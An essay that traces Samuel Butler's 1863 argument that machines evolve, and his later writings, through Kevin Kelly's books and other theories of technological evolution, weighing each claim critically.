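# Samuel Butler in Kevin Kelly's writings and theories of technological evolution

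## What did Butler claim about the evolution of machines?

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was an English writer, best known for the satirical novel *Erewhon*, who farmed sheep in New Zealand as a young man. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. In it, Butler argued that machines descend from earlier machines, that people select them for their usefulness, and that they will one day rule us. The letter is one of the earliest statements of the idea that technology evolves, which many others have since held, including the American technology writer Kevin Kelly.

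Butler took his model from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), which he read soon after reaching the colony. Darwin's theory requires inheritance, variation and selection. Inheritance means that offspring mostly resemble their parents, and variation means that they also differ from them in small ways. Selection occurs because animals and plants produce more young than can survive, and those whose differences happen to help them tend to live longer and leave more young. Over many generations the small differences add up within a lineage (a line of descent), and one ancestral form can give rise to several new ones. Darwin's variation is largely blind, meaning that it arises whether or not it will be useful. The theory doesn't strictly require living things. Variation and selection can occur wherever different versions of a thing arise, some are kept and copied more than others,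 and the kept ones shape the next round.

Butler understood Darwin's theory well. In December 1862 he had published a dialogue about it in the *Press*, which R. A. Streatfeild later reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). The dialogue uses local animals to explain selection. The settlers' cats had multiplied by eating the quail. When food ran short, famine would kill the weaker and less cunning cats and spare the best, much as a farmer improves a flock by culling it. Darwin came across a copy and sent it to a magazine editor, hoping to have it reprinted, and praised "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory.

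The American botanist Asa Gray had already applied the same reasoning to artefacts. In *Darwin on the origin of species*, his review of Darwin's book for the *Atlantic Monthly* in July 1860, Gray asked readers to imagine boats that could breed. Fitting a new rig or rudder to an old boat corresponds to variation, and the boat's young would inherit the change. People would choose the best sorts for each use, and the first boat would in time give rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the forms in between went out of use. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, this is perhaps the first published comparison of its kind. Gray used the boats only to illustrate how species diverge, whereas Butler wrote about the machines themselves and asked where their evolution was heading.

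### The five claims

Butler proposed that machines form a new kingdom of life, which he called the mechanical kingdom, alongside the plant and animal kingdoms. He mixed his claims about it with jokes, but five of them are distinct enough to test.

1. Machines form lineages. Each derives from earlier machines, and someone who knew enough could trace the descent.
2. Human selection, in which people keep useful machines and drop others, does for machines what natural selection does for organisms.
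3. Machines change far faster than organisms do.
4. Machines reproduce only through people, until they develop "reproductive organs" of their own.
5. Machines will end up supreme over humanity.

Butler traced the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, back to the lever, wedge, inclined plane, screw and pulley, and then, since analogy "would lead us one step further", to the lever alone as their common ancestor. The phrase plays on Darwin's statement that analogy led him to a single prototype for all animals and plants, which an opponent had quoted at Butler in the *Press* three months earlier. The lever is poor evidence of descent. A pulley and a lever obey the same mechanical principle, but it doesn't follow that anybody made the first pulley by modifying a lever, and Butler offered no intermediate forms. He said he knew too little about natural history or machinery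 to sort machines into genera and species, and left the job to others.

The watch is a better example because its descent is historically documented. Watches developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler compared their shrinking with that of the vertebrates, some of whose early forms were much larger than their living relatives. He added that watches might one day replace clocks altogether, and that clocks would then die out as the saurians did. Clocks have survived so far, but his reasoning is sound enough as an account of how selection might work when two related forms compete for the same use and the handier one wins.

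Butler's most interesting example is in a footnote. Rudimentary organs, such as the human tailbone, are parts that no longer do anything but were inherited from ancestors that used them. When a friend asked whether any machine had one, Butler pointed to the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. He explained that this part was broad and flat on early pipes, so that a smoker could stand the pipe on a table without the hot bowl marking it, and that it had since shrunk to a stub through disuse. A pipe-maker would have reason to add the knob only if he were copying earlier pipes. The knob is therefore evidence of descent of a kind that the lever cannot supply, although it is one case and Butler himself called it imperfect.

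Butler thought useless leftover parts were rarer in machines than in animals because people notice and remove them promptly, while natural selection works slowly. He considered natural selection more reliable, though, since people make mistakes about what to keep. The speed of human selection would partly explain why machines change so fast, but Butler had no measurements of how fast they change. He only compared the "gigantic strides" from lever to steamship with the slow progress of plants and animals.

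Butler described how machines inherit and how people select them, but he said almost nothing about where new variants come from. An inventor sets out to make a better machine, whereas a sheep breeder has to wait for a promising lamb. If most changes to machines are deliberate, selection plays a much smaller role than it does in nature, and the parallel with Darwin is weaker than Butler made it look in the letter.

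Butler acknowledged that machines could not yet reproduce on their own. They already helped to make other machines, but he joked that the courtship of two steam engines was a long way off. Until then, people would have to build, fuel and repair them. He took some comfort in this, expecting machines to treat us kindly on the whole, as we treat horses and dogs, because they would need us.

The prediction that machines would become supreme is the most loosely argued of the five. Butler reasoned that because more people every day were spending their lives tending or improving machines, the outcome was "simply a question of time". But if people keep machines only for their usefulness, selection should keep producing useful machines, and it is not obvious how it would ever produce masters. Butler had no answer to this in 1863. He closed by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that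 if readers found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

### Machines as limbs

Two years later, back in England, Butler sent the *Press* a second article, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's thoughts"), which appeared on 29 July 1865. Correcting "a previous correspondent", by which he meant himself, Butler argued that machines are extra limbs and that it was a mistake to treat them as separate creatures and expect them to triumph over us. In his view, an ape that learned to carry a stick had lengthened its arm, and people have been adding to their bodies ever since. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Butler concluded satirically that rich and poor now differ in bodily organisation more than any two races do, since only a rich man can attach a steamship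 to himself.

This changes what is evolving, from lineages of machines in the 1863 letter to lineages of people together with their tools in 1865. Butler kept the idea of descent, writing that the new limbs "descended with modifications". The last two claims hardly fit the new view, since a limb has no need to reproduce by itself and cannot very well conquer the body it serves. Butler also partly filled the gap about variation. He wrote that the limbs of animals took their shape from chances the animals could not control, but that people add to their own by forethought.

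Butler developed both views at the same time and used both in *Erewhon*. His preface to the revised edition (1901) records that the *Reasoner*, a London paper, published "The Mechanical Creation", his enlarged version of the 1863 letter, on 1 July 1865. "Lucubratio Ebria" appeared in Christchurch four weeks later.

### Clover and the bee

*Erewhon* (1872) describes a hidden country whose people destroyed most of their machinery about five hundred years before the narrator arrives. The treatise that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines", takes up three chapters. Its fictional author restates the 1863 argument and adds answers to objections.

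The treatise answers the main objection, that machines have no reproductive system, by defining a reproductive system simply as a system for reproduction and pointing out that other machines already produce nearly every machine systematically. People have to take part, but red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people are part of the machines' system in the same way. Another objection is that machines do not make their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. The treatise replies with the examples of the butterfly, whose egg becomes a caterpillar, and of ants, most of which leave the breeding to others. It describes a steam engine as a society of parts, each with its own specialised breeders in the workshops.

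The comparison with bees and clover is clever, and it improves on the letter by showing that a species can depend on another and still reproduce. But the analogy is less close than it looks, because the bee only carries pollen, while the clover seed itself contains what makes the next plant a clover. For a steam engine, the equivalent is in drawings, tools and the heads of engineers, so people do much of the seed's job for machines as well as the bee's.

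The treatise also answers the objection that Butler had passed over in 1863, that machines exist only as long as they serve us. It replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". If people lost every machine, down to knives and clothing, along with the knowledge of how to make more, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. People also cannot stop selecting machines. Machines cannot struggle against one another, so people do it for them, and whoever fails to adopt the better machine and scrap the worse falls behind a competitor who does. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, treats this dependence as the central point of the argument, in which a partnership that began by benefiting both sides becomes unequal. In this version, machines can gain supremacy without a revolt, through a long series of choices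 that are each sensible for the person making them.

In the opening chapter of *The Book of the Machines*, the writer says he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are turning into something else. He compares their last thousand years of progress with a supposed twenty million years of conscious life. A rival author in the novel replies that machines are limbs, but he loses the argument. The Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settle on after a long argument about whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle.

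### How seriously did he mean it?

Reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon* for a joke at Darwin's expense, which embarrassed Butler. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the idea that machines would supplant humanity an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first worked out "for mere fun". He said he had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible, and that his target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity by comparing it with nature. The following month, in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he publicly denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", but did not name the book he was aiming at.

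In the letter to Darwin, Butler was apologising to a man he admired, so he had reason to play the argument down. Fifteen years later he described everything else he had written on biology as a development of the machine chapters. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, compares that remark with the letter and concludes that Butler knew pretty well that he was breaking down the division between living things and machines. The 1901 preface also suggests that he took the limb theory seriously, since he wrote there that it had led him to his later theory of heredity, which he believed "to be quite sound". Butler probably believed that tools and organs are the same kind of thing, though he probably did not expect machines to take over.

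Butler's later theory put him at odds with Darwin, and Kelly is interested in him as a critic of Darwin. In four books, from *Life and Habit* (1878) to *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887), Butler accepted that species evolve and that the fittest survive, but denied that selection acting on chance variations alone could account for evolution. As Allen explains, he sided with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck: animals vary in response to their needs, and their descendants inherit the results through a kind of unconscious memory. He also accused Darwin of slighting earlier evolutionists. Later work in genetics contradicted Butler's view of heredity. When applied to machines, though, his theory explained how variation arises, which the 1863 letter had not done. Inventors respond to needs and pass on what they learn.

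## What does Kevin Kelly take from Butler?

Kevin Kelly, who helped found *Wired* magazine, has written two books about the likeness between technology and life. The annotated bibliography of the first, *Out of Control* (1994), lists two works by Butler. One is the 1863 letter, which Kelly describes as "suggesting the biological nature of machines". The other is *Evolution, Old and New* (1879), in which Butler sided with earlier evolutionists against Darwin, and which Kelly calls "still persuasive". The second book, *What Technology Wants* (2010), comes much closer to Butler's thesis, but its index has no entry for Butler. So Kelly knew of Butler by 1994 and thought well of him, but most of the similarities between their ideas could have come from Darwin as easily as from Butler.

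Kelly and Butler also came to the subject differently. Butler had read Darwin and looked at machines with his theory in mind, whereas Kelly started from computer networks. As Kelly tells it, he spent most of his twenties travelling in Asia with almost no possessions, and admired the Amish for owning so little. In the early 1980s he borrowed a computer to run a mail-order business, joined an experimental online network, and found it "unexpectedly organic". A message sent over such a network breaks into pieces, which take whatever routes the traffic allows and rejoin at the other end. This reminded him of how messages travel through an anthill.

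### Breeding what nobody can design

In *Out of Control*, Kelly argues that the made and the born are merging. Engineers are altering living things and building machines that behave more and more like living things. He thinks the second trend is unavoidable. In Kelly's summary of the book, the more complex our machines and institutions become, the more biological we have to make them to manage them. Beyond a certain complexity, nobody can plan every part of a machine, but people can breed it.

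One of Kelly's examples is the computer scientist Danny Hillis's work on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. The best networks use the fewest comparisons. Hillis filled a computer with random networks for lists of sixteen numbers, then repeatedly kept those that sorted best and let them produce altered and recombined copies. The networks stopped improving at 65 comparisons. He then added a second population, made up of test lists, which multiplied when the networks failed to sort them. With this addition, the networks improved to 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design. Hillis told Kelly that he would rather fly in a plane running software evolved this way than one running software he had written himself.

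People who breed machines give up control of them, and often give up understanding them too. Kelly calls this "a great bargain", since in return people get machines that can adapt and repair themselves. Butler also expected people to lose control of machines, but he presented it as a defeat.

Artificial evolution supplies the source of variation that Butler's letter lacked. The artist and programmer Karl Sims, whom Kelly also describes, wrote a program that displays a set of pictures and asks a viewer to pick a favourite. It then makes random changes to the formula behind that picture and displays the offspring. The viewer is doing what Butler called human selection, and the variation is blind, as it is in Darwin's theory. In Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray, nobody chooses. Short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processor time. Ray started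 with a program of 80 instructions, and parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared that reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code. Ray had to build the programs' world and keep it running, but they reproduced without the human help that Butler's machines needed, as clover needs the bee.

Hillis, Sims and Ray deliberately built variation and selection into their systems. Their work shows that the process can operate on artefacts, but not that ordinary technology develops this way. Someone designing a steam engine or a telephone doesn't produce thousands of random versions and keep the best.

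Melanie Mitchell (1995), reviewing *Out of Control* for *Technology Review*, thought the reporting was the best part of the book and the philosophy the weakest. Mitchell directed the adaptive computation programme at the Santa Fe Institute and expected biologically inspired methods to be the future of computing, so she did not object to the general idea. She complained that Kelly used words such as "evolution" and "the Net" as if they explained something. He wrote that swarms and networks follow a logic and a kind of causation different from the ordinary ones. Mitchell replied with the more modest point that networks have many connected parts and their behaviour is hard to analyse mathematically. Kelly closes the book with nine principles for making lifelike systems, such as building control from the bottom up, and calls them the "Nine Laws of God". Mitchell thought they were nice observations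 but said they left all the details to the scientists.

Mitchell also worried that an "almost religious faith in evolution" would set artificial intelligence back, since methods that borrowed from evolution were "promising but not proven". Kelly had predicted that artificial evolution would be the most potent force in technology, and so far her caution looks justified. Developers train the neural networks behind today's language models mainly by gradient descent, which calculates what small change to each of billions of numbers will reduce the error. This is nearly the opposite of blind variation. Kelly's bargain still describes these systems rather well, because the engineers who train them can't fully explain how they work.

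### Postdarwinism

Chapters 18 and 19 of *Out of Control*, where Kelly sets out what he calls postdarwinism, help explain his interest in *Evolution, Old and New*. He accepts that natural selection happens but denies that selection acting on random mutations is enough to account for life, and he proposes three additions.

Kelly's first addition is symbiosis. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that complex cells arose when simpler ones merged, a large change that came from combining whole organisms rather than from many small mutations. The second is self-organisation. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had simulated large networks of genes that switch one another on and off. He found that even randomly wired networks can settle into a few stable patterns, which suggests that selection doesn't have to create all the order in living things. The last is directed variation. In 1988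 the biologist John Cairns and his colleagues reported that starving bacteria, given a sugar they could not digest, seemed to acquire the mutation they needed more often than chance would allow.

These additions have fared differently. Biologists now accept that the mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria, but they don't see this as a problem for natural selection, which still determines whether a merged cell survives. Self-organisation is also compatible with selection. Directed mutation would have been a real departure from Darwin, but in later experiments, starvation raised the mutation rate across the bacterial genome without directing mutations to where they would be useful.

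As further evidence, Kelly wrote that naturalists had seen no new species arise in the wild, that breeders had produced no new animal species, and that computer evolution produced a burst of novelty and then stalled. The claim about the wild was already wrong, because in 1950 the botanist Marion Ownbey had described two species of goatsbeard that arose in the north-western United States within a few decades, after introduced European species hybridised there. The stalling of computer evolution is a better point, although it may only show that the simulated worlds were too simple.

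Postdarwinism was probably a second reason Kelly valued Butler. This is an inference, because Kelly doesn't explain in his bibliography why he found the 1879 book persuasive, but his doubts about random mutation are much the same as those in Butler's later books. Butler was extending Darwin's theory in 1863 and attacking it by 1879, but the two works fit together better in a book about machines than in one about biology, because inventors, unlike bacteria, aim at what they need.

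### The seventh kingdom

*What Technology Wants* extends the argument from particular machines to technology as a whole, which Kelly calls the technium, a word he was already using in *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* (2007). He treats it as one thing because technologies depend on one another. As he points out, making a hammer takes a saw to cut the handle, and making a saw takes a hammer to pound the blade. Electricity needs mines or dams, and mines need machinery. He credits Johann Beckmann, a German professor of economics, with first seeing these crafts as a connected body of knowledge, in an 1802 textbook that revived the word "technology".

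The technium is much broader than Butler's mechanical kingdom. David Nye's review in *American Scientist* quotes Kelly's definition, which includes "culture, art, social institutions, and intellectual creations of all types". Kelly calls it the seventh kingdom of life, after animals, plants, fungi and three kingdoms of micro-organisms, and traces its origin to the atom. In his account, matter organised itself into life, life produced minds, and minds produced technology in one long process.

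Butler told a similar story in his 1863 letter, where he wrote that the vegetable kingdom had developed from the mineral, the animal had followed the vegetable, and "an entirely new kingdom" had now sprung up. Both men put machines at the end of a series that begins with lifeless matter. The similarity is striking, and Kelly had listed the letter in his bibliography sixteen years earlier, but this doesn't prove that he took the idea from Butler. Anyone who believes that life arose from matter and that machines resemble life could arrive at the same series independently. Kelly also thinks of technology as a body that human minds have built for their ideas, which resembles Butler's other theory, that machines are limbs.

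Kelly's wider definition creates a problem that Butler did not have. People can choose among many watches, but there is only one technium, with no rivals to outcompete and no offspring. It can grow and change, and selection can act on the things inside it. So when Kelly writes that the technium evolves, he must mean either that its parts evolve or that the whole develops, as an embryo does. Development is a different process from evolution and usually follows a set course, which may be why Kelly finds it natural to ask where technology is going.

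Kelly disagrees with Butler on one detail, whether technologies go extinct. Butler thought clocks might die out as the saurians had, but Kelly maintains that technologies hardly ever disappear. He took a page of tools from a Montgomery Ward mail-order catalogue of the 1890s and found that somebody still made every item on it. Enthusiasts can revive a tool from old drawings and specimens, whereas the dodo's genes were lost with the last dodo. Kelly uses the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge's study of cornets to show that designs can borrow from distant or long-abandoned relatives, which animals cannot do.

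### Were the inventions inevitable?

Kelly holds that three forces shape evolution. Physical constraint limits what can exist, since animals and bridges obey the same laws of mechanics. Historical accident determines which of the possible forms comes first and so influences the later ones. The third force is natural selection in living things, which fits organisms to their surroundings, and human choice in technology. Butler held that people's choices alone shape machines, but Kelly thinks physics and history shape them too, and that physics largely decides the broad outline. In a passage collected by organism.earth, he writes that new technologies will come whatever we do, but "the character of each technology is up to us."

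Kelly's main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages or inventors independently arrive at the same form. Eyes of similar design have evolved several times in animals that didn't inherit them from a common ancestor. Similarly, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the patent office in Washington on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Boing Boing's 2010 review of *What Technology Wants* sums up Kelly's conclusion by calling the usual picture of the inventor a romantic fairy tale.

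Kelly limits his claim about inevitability, using a funnel-like model he borrows from Hillis. Perhaps ten thousand people think of a possible invention at about the same time. One in ten of them sees how it might work, one in ten of those works out the practical details, and so on until a single version catches on. Someone is almost certain to have the idea, but it is not certain who will succeed with it or what the final design will be. On this view, some kind of electric light was bound to follow electricity, but Edison's bulb could have had a different shape. Kelly also draws on the economist W. Brian Arthur's theory that new technologies combine older ones, which would explain why an invention becomes likely once its parts exist.

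Coincidences such as the telephone are weaker evidence than they look. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several messages at once down a telegraph wire, with much the same equipment. That both arrived at the telephone shows that it was likely in the America of 1876, but not that it had always been likely. Societies that had no contact with each other provide a better test. Farming and writing arose separately in the Old World and the New, which supports Kelly. But although craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, no one there is known to have built a cart. They had no horses or oxen to pull one, so even an invention as useful as the wheel may depend on chance local conditions.

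### Does evolution have a direction?

In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly treats technology as continuing a drive towards complexity and diversity that he finds in life. The biologist Jerry Coyne objected to this foundation in his 2010 *New York Times* review, arguing that evolution has no built-in direction. Natural selection favours whichever traits lead to more offspring under current conditions. Those traits sometimes make a body more complicated, but they can also make it simpler, as when tapeworms lost their guts and fleas lost their wings.

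Kelly knew that most biologists would disagree with his view of progress in evolution, and according to Joseph Reagle's review of the book, he concedes that it is unorthodox. He again uses convergence to defend it. If life keeps arriving at the same forms, he reasons, its course can't be mere chance, and a rerun of evolution would produce much the same things.

Convergence shows that similar conditions produce similar results, not that life progresses. Fish in dark caves have lost their eyes many times independently, just as eyes have evolved many times. Coyne's argument about life is the stronger one, and it weakens the cosmic story in Kelly's book. A reviewer for Bookforum called the book "theological" because of Kelly's belief in a preordained path. The narrower claim, that technology has a direction, could still hold without the biology. People write down what they learn and build on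 it, and they generally want tools that do more for less. Those are reasons to expect a trend in technology even if life has none, but they come from human history, and the idea of a seventh kingdom adds nothing to them.

### War or choice

Butler ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly responds to a similar demand from Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs and wrote a manifesto against industrial society. Kelly agrees that technology is a self-perpetuating system that nobody fully controls. He rejects Kaczynski's remedy because he thinks the system gives people more choices than it takes away, and because most people accept the tools when offered them. Kaczynski himself stocked his cabin with things bought in shops. This response to Kaczynski is probably the closest Kelly comes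 to answering Butler's letter.

The Amish are Kelly's example of a better response. They do adopt new technologies, despite their reputation, but slowly. A few members try something, the others watch how it affects family and community life, and the bishops decide whether to allow it. Kelly recommends that everyone else likewise test technologies in use, keep assessing them and redirect the harmful ones to better purposes, because he thinks outright bans seldom last. Kelly's page about the book refers to aligning ourselves with the long-term imperatives of a "near-living system".

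This advice conflicts with the argument in *Erewhon* that competition leaves people little choice about adopting better machines. Kelly recalls noticing a similar pressure as a boy, when the car seemed able to make people serve it and to push them into acquiring motorways, drive-in cinemas and fast food as well. The Amish escape the pressure partly because they don't have to compete with their neighbours in everything, and partly because the society around them supplies what they do not make. It isn't clear that a whole country could do the same, and Kelly's advice works best for individuals and small groups.

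Kelly is just as unworried about artificial intelligence. In "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", a 2017 essay for *Wired*, he argued that the fear of a takeover rests on mistaken assumptions. Intelligence is a mixture of many abilities rather than one quantity, he wrote, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He illustrated this with evolution, which he said is not a ladder with humans at the top, because every living species has been evolving for equally long and is equally evolved. He also argued that human minds are not general-purpose and machine minds won't be either, that there is no evidence intelligence can grow without limit, and that thinking alone would not solve most problems, since experiments take time. His point about evolution is sound biology, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2010 book, in which evolution has a direction and minds come late in it.

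The argument about many abilities is also weaker than it sounds. If a machine matched people at every ability that mattered and beat them at most, it would be clear what calling it smarter meant, even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. And a single AI model can now write programs, prove theorems and answer medical questions, which makes it more general than Kelly's essay would lead one to expect. Kelly has kept his view of intelligence. In "Artificial Intelligences, So Far", a 2025 blog post, he insisted on the plural because there are already many kinds of AI with different strengths. "The Periodic Table of Cognition", from the same year, suggests that intelligence is a compound of simpler elements that nobody has yet identified.

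If correct, Kelly's essay would count against Butler's 1863 prediction of machine supremacy. It wouldn't affect the argument in *Erewhon* about human dependence on machines, because a machine that people cannot live without doesn't need to be intelligent.

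## How have other theorists used Butler's analogy?

Most later theorists of technology who mention Butler credit him with asking whether machines evolve, then give their own answer. Others don't mention him when they compare technology with life, a comparison that any reader of Darwin could make. George Dyson, an American historian of technology, makes the most use of Butler.

### Software as a form of life

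Dyson named his book *Darwin among the Machines* (1997) after the 1863 letter. In a set of excerpts, *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life* (1997), he quotes Butler's recollection of how the idea came to him. Butler had reasoned that if living things were only very complicated machines, machines might one day become complicated enough to count as living. Dyson thinks this is happening in software.

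His main historical evidence is a series of experiments that the mathematician Nils Barricelli began in 1953 on an early electronic computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Barricelli set up a ring of 512 cells, filled some with random numbers chosen by drawing playing cards, and applied fixed rules that copied the numbers to new positions. A number could reproduce only if different numbers were present. Groups of numbers soon began to reproduce together, and some could restore members he had deleted, but parasites also appeared. Within a few hundred generations a single variety would fill the ring and evolution would stop, so Barricelli varied the rules from place to place and swapped segments between separate runs.

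Most of the successful new varieties arose when groups exchanged numbers, and Barricelli concluded that mutation and selection alone could not explain evolution. Dyson links this to the question Butler asked in *Luck, or Cunning?* The link is weak. Barricelli had written the rules so that numbers depended on one another, which made cooperation likely to matter. An exchange between two groups is also a chance variation, subject to selection like any other, and involves no cunning.

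Dyson sees commercial software as a continuation of the experiment. Programmers copy, combine, borrow and steal code, and successful code spreads to more computers and often outlives the company that first sold it. He raises the objection that people design and copy software, whereas organisms vary at random and reproduce on their own. He replies that a program corresponds to a molecule of DNA, which also depends on a host. Butler made the same argument about clover and the bee. The argument addresses the copying but not the design, because no cell writes its own DNA with a purpose in mind.

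Dyson also suggests that intelligence is evolving in computer networks. Barricelli had described a species as a collective problem-solver because its members try out many combinations of genes at once, and Dyson adds that "efficient search is what intelligence is all about." By that definition, natural selection is intelligent, and so is any network in which good code displaces bad, whether or not the network understands anything.

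Lynn Margulis, the biologist whose work on merged cells Kelly drew on, reviewed Dyson's book in *Perfection in grenade throwing* (Times Higher Education, 1998). She noted that Dyson sides with Butler against Darwin in thinking that living things help to direct their own evolution, and said she agreed. She also quoted another of Butler's early letters, signed "Lunaticus", in which he imagined that improved telegraphs would let a settler in a back-country hut sell his wool in London and listen to an oratorio there. Dyson takes this as a forecast of something like the World Wide Web. It was a good guess about telecommunications, but Butler could have made it without any theory of how machines evolve.

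### Where do new machines come from?

The American historian George Basalla treats Butler as a forerunner in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that Basalla discusses Butler together with Augustus Pitt-Rivers, a Victorian collector who saw artefacts as ideas in solid form. Pitt-Rivers attempted some of the sorting that Butler had left to others. He arranged Australian weapons in series from a plain stick to clubs, boomerangs and shields. But the weapons were all more or less recent, and he ordered them by shape, so his series show how one form could have turned into another but don't establish that it did.

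In Basalla's own theory, as Philip Brey explains in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (2008), a type of artefact such as the hammer corresponds to a species, and each hammer to a member of it. New artefacts derive from older ones. People make the changes deliberately, and economic, military, social and cultural pressures affect which versions they keep making. Like Butler, Basalla has people do the selecting, but he explains more fully what makes a machine worth keeping. His history of the wheel shows how far usefulness depends on circumstances. Between about AD 300 and 700, people in the Near East and North Africa largely gave up wheeled transport because pack camels served them better.

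Basalla admitted that he could not fully explain how novel artefacts arise. Butler had left much the same question open in 1863. The economist W. Brian Arthur quotes Basalla's admission in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) and tries to provide the missing explanation.

Arthur names Butler often, but mainly for raising the question of how machines evolve. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, a *New Scientist* essay from the same year, he wrote that Butler had called for a theory of evolution for machines and that nobody had quite supplied one since. Ten years later he told a seminar in South Africa that the question had "stuck with" him, according to STIAS's *Combinatorial evolution* (2019). This is a little unfair to Butler, who had offered human selection as an answer. Butler's answer is close to the one Arthur rejects, in which designers produce many variants and the better ones pass on their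 small differences to later designs.

Arthur objects that small differences don't add up to a radically new machine. His usual example is the jet engine. In a piston-engined aircraft, burning fuel pushes pistons that turn a propeller. In a jet engine, a compressor squeezes incoming air into a combustor, where burning fuel heats it. The hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor, then leaves the back as a jet that pushes the aircraft forward. Small improvements to pistons would never produce a jet engine. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, created his by combining compressors, combustors and turbines, which engineers already had. Arthur calls this combinatorial evolution. People build new technologies by combining existing ones, and some of the new ones become components of later technologies.

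Combining existing technologies can't explain every new one, since nobody could make a hospital scanner from flint alone. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, therefore adds that people occasionally discover a new natural phenomenon, such as the magnetic behaviour of atomic nuclei, and use existing instruments to harness it. He also accepts that variation and selection improve a technology once it exists, as with the helicopter and the mobile phone.

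Arthur says much more than Butler did about where new machines come from, but he overstates the contrast with Darwin. Compressors had their own lineage in the superchargers of piston engines, and turbines had been improving for decades in ships and power stations. Whittle also had to modify both heavily before they would work together in an aircraft. The jet engine therefore owed much to gradual change as well as combination. Arthur's theory also needs selection, because most combinations are useless and somebody has to discard them. It explains what is available to inventors better than it explains how they find the few combinations that succeed.

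### Techniques and memes

The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that techniques evolve and that artefacts are the wrong thing to study. In a lecture, *Natural History and Economic History* (2000), he called the comparison of animals with stone axes or bicycles "inherently foolish and unproductive". A technique, in his sense, is a set of instructions for getting something done, so building a bicycle and riding it are different techniques. A technique replicates when people repeat it or teach it to others, and they select it by choosing to use it again.

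Techniques rest on what Mokyr calls useful knowledge, which he compares to genes. Some techniques need a great deal of it and others almost none, as when Europeans took cinchona bark for malaria without any idea why it worked. The comparison fails in one respect, because knowledge can survive after the technique is lost. Mokyr (1997), in *Innovation and Selection in Evolutionary Models of Technology*, gives the example of Su Sung's great clock, built in China in 1086. Later generations forgot how to make it, but in the twentieth century Joseph Needham and his colleagues reconstructed it from the original pictures and some guesswork.

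The anthropologist Robert Aunger stays closer to Darwin. In *The Electric Meme* (2002) he describes two lines of descent that influence each other, one of artefacts and one of memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that spread by copying. Basalla and Mokyr accept that people innovate on purpose, but Aunger holds that variation is blind even in design, because the designer's mind produces and discards variants by a process the designer does not control. Brey compares these three theories without mentioning Butler. He considers Basalla's only weakly analogous to biological evolution and the other two strongly analogous.

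The physicist John Ziman wanted to turn the comparison from a metaphor into a proper model. He made the case in *The industrial evolution* (1996), again without naming Butler, and then edited *Technological Innovation as an Evolutionary Process* (2000), a volume by economists, historians, anthropologists and others. Thomas Misa, who reviewed it for American Scientist (2001), thought its solid achievement was to get beyond blind variation, which several contributors considered a poor description of organised research. But the contributors disagreed about what was evolving, and their candidates included nations, companies, artefacts and gene-like "techno-memes". Misa found this remarkable, and it is a serious weakness in a book intended to build a model.

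### Machines that would breed

The computer scientists Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin make a distinction that clears up some of the confusion in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their book *Rise of the Self-Replicators*. They separate technology that evolves through people from machines that would reproduce themselves and evolve, which they call evo-replicators. Butler wrote about the first when he discussed human selection, and about the second when he predicted that machines would develop reproductive organs. Basalla, Arthur and Mokyr take up only the first, whereas Taylor and Dorin value Butler chiefly for the second. Dyson alternates between the two subjects.

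Even a complete record of how bicycle designs developed from earlier ones would not be evidence about whether machines will ever reproduce themselves. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, acknowledge that nobody has yet built the large self-reproducing machines that Butler and his successors imagined, although computer viruses do copy themselves.

Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, also imagined machines that could reproduce and evolve. In about 1867 he described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine that might make others like itself. The copies would differ slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep going longest. Because the variation is accidental and the selection natural, Marshall's machine is more Darwinian than anything in Butler's letter. Taylor and Dorin trace the idea to his reading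 in psychology, to the philosopher Herbert Spencer and to Charles Babbage's calculating machines. Marshall's paper was not published until 1994.

### Objections to the analogy

Ziman thought the most serious difficulty with the analogy was that inventors vary their designs on purpose. They learn from failures and picture a device before they build it. Brey answers that designers, like animal breeders, have aims but lack full control over the outcome. Once a product is on sale, its designer has even less influence over whether it succeeds. Brey adds that choice also plays a part in nature, as when animals pick their mates.

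Butler could have agreed with all of this, since human selection is purposeful by definition. But this argument addresses only half of the objection, because engineers devise the variations, which neither breeders nor animals choosing mates do. Human selection also doesn't explain where variations come from.

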